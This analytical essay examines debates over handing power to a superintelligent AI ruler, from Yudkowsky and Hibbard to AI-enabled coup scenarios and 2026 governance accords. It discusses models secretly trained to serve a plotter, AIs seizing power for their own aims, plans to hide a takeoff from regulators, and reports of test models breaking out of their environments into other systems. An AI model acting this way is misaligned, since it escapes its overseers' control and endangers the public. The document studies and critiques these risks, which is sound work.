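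Samantha Atkins told Yudkowsky in 2001 that many extropians were uncomfortable with the Sysop. She seems to have hoped that people could deliberately keep the process slow, so that nobody got too far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that a hostile AI would refuse to slow down. If all the Friendly ones agreed to wait, he argued, somebody would eventually build one that wasn't Friendly, and it would overtake them.

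Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The lead is larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller if competitors need one another's products, share standards or can learn what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added some of his own, but the two disagreed about which would matter most. Hanson thought that early life had wiped out all its rivals, but that farming and industry had produced less unequal results because information had become much harder to keep secret.

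Yudkowsky also objected that having a lead doesn't make a mind dangerous. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he said he hoped for a Friendly AI that would rise suddenly and could modify itself a billion times in a row without any risk to its values. Hanson wanted to make a large lead less likely, but Yudkowsky expected one anyway and wanted the right AI to have it.

### How far ahead is far enough?

A lead measured in months means little unless we also know how fast the leader is improving. If capability doubles every $d$ months and the nearest rival is $L$ months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

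$$2^{L/d}.$$

If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leading project only 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be right, because leaks and shared standards shorten the lead, $L$, while recursivity shortens the doubling time, $d$, and the advantage depends on $L/d$.

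The doubling time may also change. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, because better AIs do better research. A leader six months ahead has an advantage of about 3.5 times after four years, and 30 times only nine months later. Like Worley's endless doublings, this model eventually breaks down, in this case after five years. If good ideas instead become harder to find and each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, the same lead gives an advantage of about 1.2 times after four years, and the advantage keeps shrinking. The value of a lead therefore depends heavily on whether better AIs speed up research more than its growing difficulty slows it down.

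AI companies have mostly looked like Hanson's ordinary competitors. Several, in more than one country, sell models of roughly comparable ability. They use similar chips, hire one another's staff and read one another's papers, and some release models that anyone can download and modify. This is good evidence that $L$ is small when people do most of the research and talk about it. It is weaker evidence about a time when AIs do most of the research, because an AI won't take its discoveries to a rival company as a human researcher can by changing jobs. Outsiders can also compare only the models they can test, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released.

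Companies already use their models to write code and help with research, and they report how large a share of the work the models do. A large share may mean only a modest acceleration. If AIs do half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, provided that the remaining work doesn't grow. The last few percentage points could therefore matter more than all the others together. AIs can make better use of computing time, but experiments still require it. A high share also gives a company no lead if its rivals' models do just as much for them.

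The evidence would look different if a company began to act like UberTool. AI companies sell access to their models partly because they need the money for more chips, and every sale lets competitors see what a model can do. A company that could pay for its chips another way might keep its best model to itself and use it only to build the next one. Its rivals would have much less to copy and might not notice for some time that they had fallen behind.

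## The objection that a few builders would decide for everyone

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could get far enough ahead of the others to take charge. Other critics were more interested in who would run it. They have argued, often together, that the builders have no mandate to decide for everyone, that belief in the Singularity works like a religion, and that talk about a distant superintelligence serves people who are powerful now. Only the first claim would count directly against putting an AI in charge, because the lack of a mandate would still be a problem if the AI turned out well. The other two are reasons to doubt what the builders say.

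### Regulation and secrecy in the founding texts

Critics could read the builders' view of outside interference in *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky had put on his website. It describes the easiest path to success, which requires rich supporters in Silicon Valley, chief executives who don't object to AI, and supercomputer companies that either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye when the time comes to run the Last Program". On this path, politicians stay out of it, television ignores it, and technophobes are busy worrying about something else.

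The plan relied on hardly anyone outside a technophilic minority hearing about the Singularity and believing in it. He doubted he would be so lucky, since he thought somebody would spread the idea sooner or later. He therefore called the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" a "somewhat moot" question, but people can hear about a plan without having a say in it.

Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly to the Singularity, either because it went against their deepest moral principles or because they had learned their reflexes from *Star Trek*. He wanted supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade regulation if that failed. He also wanted them to keep copies of their work in several countries so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned all AI research, they might have to go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting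 encrypted code. He thought such a ban unlikely in the United States, and saw a slight chance that legislators would drop the idea if a ban would obviously just send the project abroad.

All this follows from his forecast, since someone who expects nanotechnological war in about ten years won't want to spend three of them applying for a licence. But he treats moral objections and *Star Trek* reflexes as the same kind of obstacle, and doesn't consider whether some of the objections might be correct. He had argued in the *Principles* that we are probably still missing some moral arguments, so he had good reason to look for them in what his opponents said.

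Yudkowsky's 2001 work on Friendly AI discusses what programmers should do if a takeoff begins unexpectedly. As a simple safeguard, he suggests counting the AI's improvements to itself. If it normally makes 1,000 in a day, it should stop improving and call its programmers once it has made 50,000 that nobody has checked, and shut down at 51,000. The programmers would then have some time to work on its goals, though how much would depend on the public mood. If people had grown used to the idea of a Singularity, the team might be able to continue in full view. Otherwise Yudkowsky feared a "global apocalyptic panic", and he wanted the team to call only the Singularity Institute's specialist in Friendliness. The specialist wasn't to tell Yudkowsky either, unless Yudkowsky was known to be significantly more competent. As a private citizen, he didn't want to know about a Singularity in progress if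 his knowing might spoil it.

To his credit, he applied the rule to himself. The danger he had in mind is plausible, since a frightened government might well bomb the laboratory. Governments keep military secrets for similar reasons, but elected officials usually know those secrets and may have to answer for them later. Here, just a few programmers would know the secret during the only hours when anyone could stop them, and if the takeoff succeeded, they might never have to answer to anybody.

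### Hibbard's case for public control

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the institute had made a basic mistake by leaving out politics. Yudkowsky had predicted that any AI rules to come out of Congress would be "completely unworkable". He had also thought regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make their AI Friendly. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that the researchers wouldn't choose the AI's goals. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than five-thousand-dollar desktops, and to be given the values of whoever owned them: profit for a corporation, military and political power for a government. He thought only a strong public movement, working through elected governments, could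 make those owners protect everyone else.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, so the danger is that somebody will do it by accident. Anyone who understood minds well enough to give an AI any values they liked could also give it values that fairly represented humanity, and Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that such a person would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as profit. He argued that everyone else would lose control of the AI whatever values they tried to give it, so a fight over its values would be a fight over "who gets to commit suicide".

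Being able to build a fair superintelligence doesn't mean that someone will choose to build one. Yudkowsky was betting that anyone who knew enough to control a superintelligence would also have good intentions. Today's AI companies can steer their models fairly well towards rules the companies write themselves, without any deep theory of morality. Yudkowsky would say that such methods will fail on a superintelligence, and he may be right, in which case the owners' incompetence matters more than their selfishness. But if ordinary companies can control what they build, Hibbard's worry is the right one.

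Goertzel thought the argument depended mostly on how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He said that if AIs with large social effects weren't capable of a hard takeoff, he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics".

Hibbard was right about the computers. The most capable AI systems now run in data centres that cost billions of dollars and belong to large companies. But Hibbard's claim that unsafe AI was "a sure thing" without a successful political movement is too strong, because a company can avoid building unsafe AI through its own care or luck.

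### One specific regulation

Yudkowsky then challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule in enough detail to enforce, which he said none of them had managed so far. Hibbard had no experience of law or politics, but he tried. His rule covered any machine that could learn and perform at least $N$ operations per second, with $N$ at perhaps $10^{15}$. Such a machine would have to start with "human happiness" as its only goal. Experts would train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to produce it.

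In the strict version, only a government project could build these machines, much as only the Manhattan Project could build atomic bombs. In a milder version, private teams could get licences if they accepted inspectors in their design groups and proved to the inspectors that their designs complied. Chips above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would shut down if someone linked too many together without a certificate. Treaties and an international inspectorate would cover other countries. Hibbard also listed ways the plan could go wrong. In one, Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hires some geniuses in Kazakhstan.

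The worst part of Hibbard's proposed law is the requirement that AIs pursue human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with this goal might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard thought this absurd, because a superintelligence could surely tell people from dolls. But it could tell them apart and still prefer the dolls if its training had rewarded it for smiling faces. The law would then have forced every large project to repeat the mistake. Hibbard himself later dropped the idea.

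Hibbard's limit on computing power is also out of date. When he chose it, it was 25 times the speed of the Earth Simulator, the Japanese machine he gave as an example. One data-centre chip, Nvidia's H100, can now perform about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second, which is roughly his limit. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses a computing threshold, but it counts the total operations used in training and sets the line at $10^{25}$. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would take about 317 years to reach that total. Any fixed number will need revising, but that is hardly a reason to have no rules. His licences and embedded inspectors would work just as well with a better limit and a better goal.

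### A mandate from whom?

Hibbard's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on these details, is that anyone who respects people enough to want a safe Singularity for them should also respect them enough to ask for their consent. The builders are risking other people's lives, and some of them think the risk is large. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI will end in disaster for all of civilisation. A surgeon who thought an operation was that likely to go catastrophically wrong would have to tell the patient first, however much good the operation might do.

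Hibbard showed that the institute lacked a mandate, but he did not show that anyone else could get one. An elected government could claim some right to take such a risk for its own citizens, but its right to take the risk for everyone else is less clear. Fewer than one person in twenty lives in the United States, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out nearly all the people a Sysop would govern. Hibbard's treaties would help, though many of the governments signing them would be dictatorships.

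Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's attempt to take everyone's wishes into account, although nobody outside the team would have agreed to the method. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought it an improvement that still ignored everything before the Singularity. He asked what would prevent somebody else from building a different AI if the first one found no common will and declined to act. He also thought that if the institute did get there first, the American government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. His example was George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee whom the government ordered to keep quiet after he tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard adds that other researchers have since published so much about encryption that the government has more or less given up. The case is therefore better evidence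 that officials try to control research than that they succeed, although an AI project would be much easier to seize than a whole field of mathematics.

He also accused the institute of contempt for ordinary people and compared its members to Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of this is unfair. A person can think that Congress would write bad rules for AI without despising voters, and Hibbard's own first attempt at a rule gave some reason for that doubt. Despite the quarrel, he became a research associate of the institute, by then called MIRI, in December 2012, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings. He kept calling for public control of AI and more openness about it. Yudkowsky now wants much stronger government action against AI developers than Hibbard ever proposed.

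### A secular religion

James Hughes, the democratic transhumanist, shared Hibbard's politics. He thought Singularitarianism appealed to libertarians partly because it left governments with nothing useful to do. If the Singularity is coming anyway and officials are too slow to affect it, only a few programmers can change how it turns out. Hughes wanted governments to deal with the dangers through regulation and security policy, as they do with other technologies.

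Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, compared the movement with religious groups that expected the world to be transformed soon. He called the Singularity Institute the messianic version because a small, devoted group was trying to build a saviour that would protect humanity from a demon. He thought that people who think this way tend to overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, and then either become fatalistic or choose the wrong remedy. He didn't conclude that the dangers were imaginary, but wanted people to know about these biases so that they could assess real risks better.

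Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* argues that belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds results from Jewish and Christian ideas about the apocalypse. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares warnings about superintelligence with a list of dates on which people have expected the world to end. Such a list can only contain failed predictions, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. A forecaster's record on smaller predictions is better evidence, and Yudkowsky's nanotechnology deadline doesn't help his case.

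None of this settles whether the belief is true, just as Georges Lemaître's religion didn't settle whether his theory of the universe's origin was true. Lemaître was a Catholic priest, and when he proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom", some physicists thought it sounded suspiciously like Genesis. Most of them changed their minds after 1965, when radio astronomers found radiation left over from the early universe.

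The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight we give to the number of people who hold it. Suppose that a certain group would expect a Singularity with probability $a$ if one were really coming, and with probability $b$ if it weren't. Learning that they expect it should multiply the odds that it is coming by

$$\frac{a}{b}.$$

If they had absorbed the idea from their culture and would believe it whether or not it was true, $a$ and $b$ are equal, and their belief is not evidence for or against the Singularity. We would have to look at their arguments, which we should do anyway.

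Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, made the religious comparison part of a broader attack. In *The Superlative Summary* (Carrico 2007), a reader who called himself Utilitarian condensed Carrico's views into ten points and answered each of them. He accepted the similarities to religion but said environmentalism and socialism shared them, so that "analysis of substance seems unavoidable". Another reader, jimf, replied that nobody inside the movement could analyse it impartially because it was a cult with an infallible leader. He recalled that a man on the SL4 list had apologised, apparently in earnest, for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and that nobody there had found this odd.

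The story may well show that people on the list had lost their sense of proportion. The charge about the leader is weaker. Utilitarian named nine prominent people in the field, from Kurzweil to Marvin Minsky, who criticised one another's ideas. Hanson and Sandberg came from the same circles as Yudkowsky and wrote some of the best objections to him. Even if the movement had been a cult, outsiders could still have checked its arguments.

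jimf had a more interesting objection, which he took from Bertrand Russell. If it would be disastrous to be wrong about something, Russell said, you should act on it only if you think it is probably true. He had the burning of heretics in mind. Utilitarian answered that this would rule out nearly all political action, since one person's chance of changing a policy is far below one half. But Russell was talking about the harm done if a belief is mistaken, and a wasted vote does very little. Paying for research on AI safety is also fairly harmless if the Singularity never comes. Giving a machine irreversible control over everybody is much closer to the bonfire, so Russell's rule is harder on the Sysop than on the institute that studied it.

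The followers of William Miller, who expected the Second Coming in 1844, could only wait for it, but people who expect a superintelligence can try to build one. This difference from earlier movements makes the comparison more worrying, because if the builders have misjudged the danger for the reasons Hughes suggests, everyone else has to live with the result. The religious objection therefore leads back to the question of a mandate.

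### Whose interests does the talk serve?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, was among the first to argue that talk of autonomous machines lets people avoid responsibility. In *One-Half of a Manifesto* (2000) he attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", roughly the belief that people are just patterns of information and that computers will soon overtake them. He too expected technology to bring huge and sudden changes, but he insisted that particular people would be responsible for them through the choices they made. He worried that cybernetic totalism could have a greater effect than earlier ideologies because the people who believed in it were also building the technology everyone used.

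Lanier also argued that hardware was improving quickly but software wasn't, and he joked that a Windows crash would save us from the robots. This argument looked stronger in 2000 than it does now, when computers learn from data many abilities that no programmer could write out by hand. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on the technical argument. Even if the Sysop was only a prediction, as Yudkowsky said, the programmers would still have decided to build an AI that might become a Sysop.

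Carrico made a related complaint, that people excited about nanotechnology paid too little attention to the politics that would determine who benefited from it. As Utilitarian understood him, Carrico valued democracy, meaning that people have a say in what affects them, for its own sake and not only for its results. Utilitarian didn't fully share that view. Someone who cares only about results can accept a Sysop that produces better ones, but Carrico would still object.

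The best-known recent version of this criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In 2023 they coined the name TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and the journal *First Monday* published their paper on it in April 2024. Modern cosmism is the hope that humans will spread through space and merge with machines, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven overlap and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who promise paradise from AI and people who warn of extinction both use the distant future to justify building systems that are too general to test properly. They say this draws attention away from biased algorithms, environmental damage and other harms that AI does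 now.

They are right that these groups share members and ancestors, many of them from the extropians' list. But people on the same mailing list can want very different things. More wanted no rulers, Hughes wanted elected ones, and Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence might rule. Ozy Brennan, in the effective altruist magazine *Asterisk*, criticised Gebru and Torres for treating such groups as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, despite supposedly being great friends with them. Although Hughes was a critic of the Singularitarians, he and Eli Sennesh also rejected the bundle, calling it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumped together incompatible views.

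In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about AI catastrophes made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. But legislators and funders have limited time and money, so they could still be neglecting one problem for the other even if the public isn't.

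Even if Gebru and Torres are right about everyone's motives, AI could still become dangerous. A company may warn of superintelligence to advertise how powerful its product is, and the warning could still be correct. Oil companies had an interest in denying climate change and solar companies have one in stressing it, but neither interest determines whether the climate is warming. Motives matter much more in choosing who will set the AI's goals, because someone who exaggerates the future to raise money would be a bad choice even if his predictions came true.

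### Builders who keep the power

So far the builders have at least meant to give their power away. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both trusted an AI with it because they thought power corrupts only humans. If that's true, the most dangerous time is before the AI takes over, while humans are still telling it what to do.

The founders of OpenAI worried about this in 2017, when it was still a non-profit and its leaders were negotiating over a new company that could raise more money. In September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk had feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. Sutskever and Brockman pointed out that Musk could create one himself under the arrangement he wanted, if he chose to, although he had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. They also asked Altman why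 being chief executive mattered so much to him. The talks failed, and Musk left the board a few months later.

The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against the company. They come from a quarrel over control, so both sides had reasons to put things dramatically, and nobody in 2017 had anything close to an AGI. Still, the leaders of a major project thought it worth arguing about which of them might become dictator of the world, and they did so without involving the public.

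In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. They consider AIs better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, expects the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and thinks even established democracies could be at risk.

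*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that a dictator today needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the country, and these people can refuse. If AIs do their work, a leader could make the whole workforce loyal to himself. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If they are replaced by 100 copies of one AI that has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance rises to 95%, because the copies all decide alike. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because each watches what the others do, but they are much less alike than copies of a program. The uniformity could also protect people, because if the AI refuses, all 100 copies refuse.

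The loyalty might also be secret. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally until it has a chance to help him, then sell it to an army that is unaware of the loyalty. Or a few people might keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack until they were ready to take over. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three ways to use these advantages: turning an existing army against the government, building a private force of machines, and winning an election before removing the limits on the winner's power.

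Someone who used AI to seize power might not keep it. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotter would have to trust his AIs to seize power for him, and couldn't easily use other people to keep them under control. If the AIs had aims of their own, they would have an excellent opportunity to take power for themselves.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. How much the last measure helps depends on how many disloyal systems a plot would need. If there are three suppliers and each has a 5% chance of selling a disloyal AI, the chance that all three do so is about one in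 8,000. But the chance that at least one does is 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier, and one might be enough. A government would therefore also have to make sure that its AIs could stop one another.

Sharing powerful AI among several groups makes a coup harder, but any of those groups might build the aggressor from Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards analogy. People who fear accidents more than dictators will therefore want fewer groups to have the technology.

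In January 2026 Anthropic wrote a refusal into a new constitution for its Claude models. The company wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help with an illegitimate one even if Anthropic asks. If the training works, this would preserve some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide now. But Anthropic does the training and can change the constitution. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-use models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Someone planning a coup from inside an AI company would presumably use a specialised model or train a new one.

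## The argument that human institutions govern no more sanely

Supporters of the Sysop and its successors have often answered their critics by pointing out that if nobody puts an AI in charge, the governments, companies and armies that run the world now will go on running it. A superintelligent ruler might go wrong in many ways, but presidents and generals go wrong too, and some already command nuclear weapons.

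Written out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some technologies are so dangerous, or soon will be, that somebody must have the power to stop people from misusing them.
2. If an AI doesn't hold this power, human governments will.
3. Nobody has shown that human governments would use it more sanely than a well-designed superintelligence.
4. The critics have therefore given us no good reason to prefer human governments.

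Anyone who shares the extropians' trust in order without a ruler will object to step 1. But even if steps 1 to 3 are all true, they give no reason to prefer the AI, because nobody has shown that a superintelligence would be saner than governments either. Similarly, the lack of a trial comparing a surgeon with a robot is hardly a reason to choose the robot, and the patient can at least look up the surgeon's record. People who want to build the AI need evidence that governments do very badly and separate evidence that an AI would do better.

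People on the mailing lists usually made this argument by demanding an alternative, as Yudkowsky did with Eugen Leitl. Nate Soares later argued in much the same way on LessWrong.

Yudkowsky's fullest account of how institutions fail is his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. It explains why he expects so little from governments, though it doesn't argue for AI rule. Sometimes the people who make a decision gain nothing by getting it right, or can't tell which of their advisers knows the answer. Sometimes a system has so many broken parts that nobody can improve it by fixing only their own.

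His most painful example is the American babies who couldn't digest food and were fed intravenously with a formula made with soybean oil, which damaged their livers and killed some of them. European hospitals had a fish-oil formula that seemed much safer, but American doctors couldn't easily get it, even though nobody involved wanted babies to die. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil formula in 2018, the year after the book appeared. The approval came years too late, but it didn't require overthrowing the agency.

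### Moloch and the Gardener

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god to whom parents supposedly sacrificed their children, for competition in which everybody gives up something valuable to get ahead. Since everybody does it, nobody gets ahead, and they have all lost what they gave up.

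One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn \$1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake \$1 a month. A filter that removes the waste costs \$300 a month to run. If $k$ farms have no filter, their monthly profit is

$$1000 - k,$$

while the farms with filters earn $700 - k$. When everyone filters, everyone earns \$700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns \$999, because he saves \$300 and suffers only \$1 of his own pollution. He gains \$299 this way whatever the others do, so one farmer after another switches off until all thousand are polluting and nobody earns anything.

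This argument goes further than the usual complaint that politicians are stupid or corrupt. Every farmer on the lake can be intelligent and well-informed and still end up with nothing, and a farmer who keeps his filter on for the sake of the others goes out of business first. Replacing the farmers with better people who face the same prices wouldn't help much.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish. It suggests that making them 95% selfish instead might be enough of a change. The lake is a hard case for this suggestion. Suppose a "95% selfish" farmer gives his own money a weight of 0.95 and other people's a weight of 0.05. Switching off his filter gains him \$299 and costs the others \$999 in total, so he still switches it off. He would leave it on only if he were less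 than about 77% selfish.

A rule would work better than kindness here. If the lake had an authority that fined polluters \$300 a month, everyone would keep their filters on, and even a completely selfish farmer should vote for it because it raises his income from nothing to \$700. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities whose members had looked after fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals for generations by watching one another and imposing small fines, often without much help from the state. Most of these communities were small groups of people who knew each other, so they are a less encouraging precedent for two hundred governments.

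Alexander objects that the people who make such rules also compete. If filters make one lake's fish more expensive, customers will buy from the next lake. He rejects the idea of an absolute ruler, who would face no competition at home but would still compete with other countries. He concludes that only something above all competition could protect what people value, and he hopes for a superintelligence that would do this, which he calls the Gardener. In Bostrom's terms, it is a singleton with good values.

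Countries do sometimes cooperate without a Gardener. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have almost entirely done so. They have made far less progress on carbon dioxide, which is much more expensive to give up. Alexander seems to have described a real and common problem whose severity depends on how much there is to gain from cheating and how easy it is to detect. An enforced treaty on one chemical also restricts people much less than a Gardener over everything would.

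The companies building the Gardener would also be under the competitive pressure that Alexander wants it to remove. A company that spends an extra year checking its system may lose to one that doesn't, much as the farmer who uses a filter loses to the farmer who doesn't. The builders would therefore have a reason to cut corners on a product that nobody could recall.

### The vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom published a version of the argument that assumes only a few bad people. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody has drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but physicists didn't know that in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made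 a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery.

The LessWrong post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* collects Bostrom's definitions. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, they can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that almost any outcome has someone who wants it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

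Some invented numbers show how demanding the policing would be. If one person in a hundred million would use a homemade bomb, a world of eight billion has 80 of them. Suppose each makes one attempt a year and the police stop 99% of attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 55\%.$$

If the police stop 99.99%, the yearly chance falls to 0.8%, which still adds up to 55% over a century. No democracy or dictatorship stops anything close to that share of its murders.

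Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with computers flagging suspicious behaviour to human officers. He does not say that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build such a system now. Human governments could in principle run it too, so the hypothesis supports a much stronger authority without settling whether that authority should be an AI. The devices would be just as good at finding people plotting against a tyrant. If no possible technology is dangerous enough to require this surveillance, the world would have taken on that danger without any benefit.

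### The record of human governments

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. He was right, since sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite's alert. Three years earlier a faulty chip costing less than a dollar had sent American commanders a false warning of an attack by as many as 2,200 Soviet missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine captain out of touch with Moscow reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships around him, until an officer named Vasily Arkhipov talked him out of it.

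A 2014 Chatham House report counted thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody came close to using nuclear weapons. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war over those four decades was about 12%, or roughly 0.3% a year. But the 1% is a guess, and historians still argue about how close some of these cases came.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. That record counts against the highest estimates of the yearly risk but barely distinguishes between the lower ones. The chance of getting through those years without nuclear use would have been 85% if the yearly risk had been 0.2%, 44% if it had been 1%, and 8% if it had been 3%.

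In 1980 and 1983, warning systems falsely indicated an attack and people declined to believe them, so it would be odd to count those cases only against the people. Supporters of AI rule can still point out that a superpower's survival shouldn't depend on the mood of one lieutenant colonel, and a different officer might have followed the manual.

Democracies also have a very good record on some less final disasters. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a reasonably free press. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, and India has had nothing comparable since independence. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million, partly because officials were afraid to report how little grain there was. But voters and the press can overlook poor nutrition for decades,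 even though they notice a famine. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, about as many extra people died in India every eight years as had died in China's famine.

The record on war is similarly mixed. Established democracies have hardly ever fought one another, but they have often fought other kinds of states, and the United States, a democracy, is the only country to have dropped atomic bombs on cities.

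The greatest advantage of human institutions may be that they can remove bad governments. By the political scientist Adam Przeworski's count, 544 elections and 577 coups led to a change of power between 1788 and 2008. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that having institutions that let people dismiss bad rulers without bloodshed mattered more than finding wise ones. Step 3 of the argument leaves this out. Citizens can put up with a fairly foolish government if they can replace it in four years, but they would need much more confidence in a ruler they could never remove.

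Like Sandberg's self-correcting society, democracy can learn from a mistake only if somebody survives it. Its successes are therefore weaker evidence about how it would handle the dangers that worry Bostrom most.

### Governments and the AI incidents of 2026

Governments had a new problem to deal with in 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models they were testing had got beyond their test environments, in Anthropic's case into other organisations' systems. The American government already had a voluntary arrangement, under a June order, that let officials examine advanced models before companies released them, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

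The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to keep them from hacking into things. Each would also have an internal team and an outside auditor check its controls, with the results going to a committee of independent directors. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

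The follow-up has been gradual. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines. The companies are to set up their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January too.

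The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company, run its own tests on a model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the models that got out did so during testing.

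People who already expect little of governments will find support for that view here. The companies that had the accidents also choose their own inspectors, and a change of vocabulary took effect before the audits did. But the accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and the next Congress or president can do that if the audits prove worthless. The incidents are also awkward evidence for AI rule, because they began when AI systems exceeded limits people had set for them.

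### The figure an AI ruler has to beat

The comparison needs numbers even if nobody knows the right ones. Suppose that human government carries a 0.2% risk of global catastrophe every year. Over a century that comes to

$$1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 18\%.$$

If people improve their institutions enough to halve the yearly risk after 25 years, the total is

$$1 - 0.998^{25} \times 0.999^{75} \approx 12\%.$$

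Over longer periods, reform matters even more:

| Yearly risk under human government | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% throughout | 18% | 86% |
| 0.2%, then 0.1% after 25 years | 12% | 64% |
| 0.2%, halving every 25 years | 9% | 10% |

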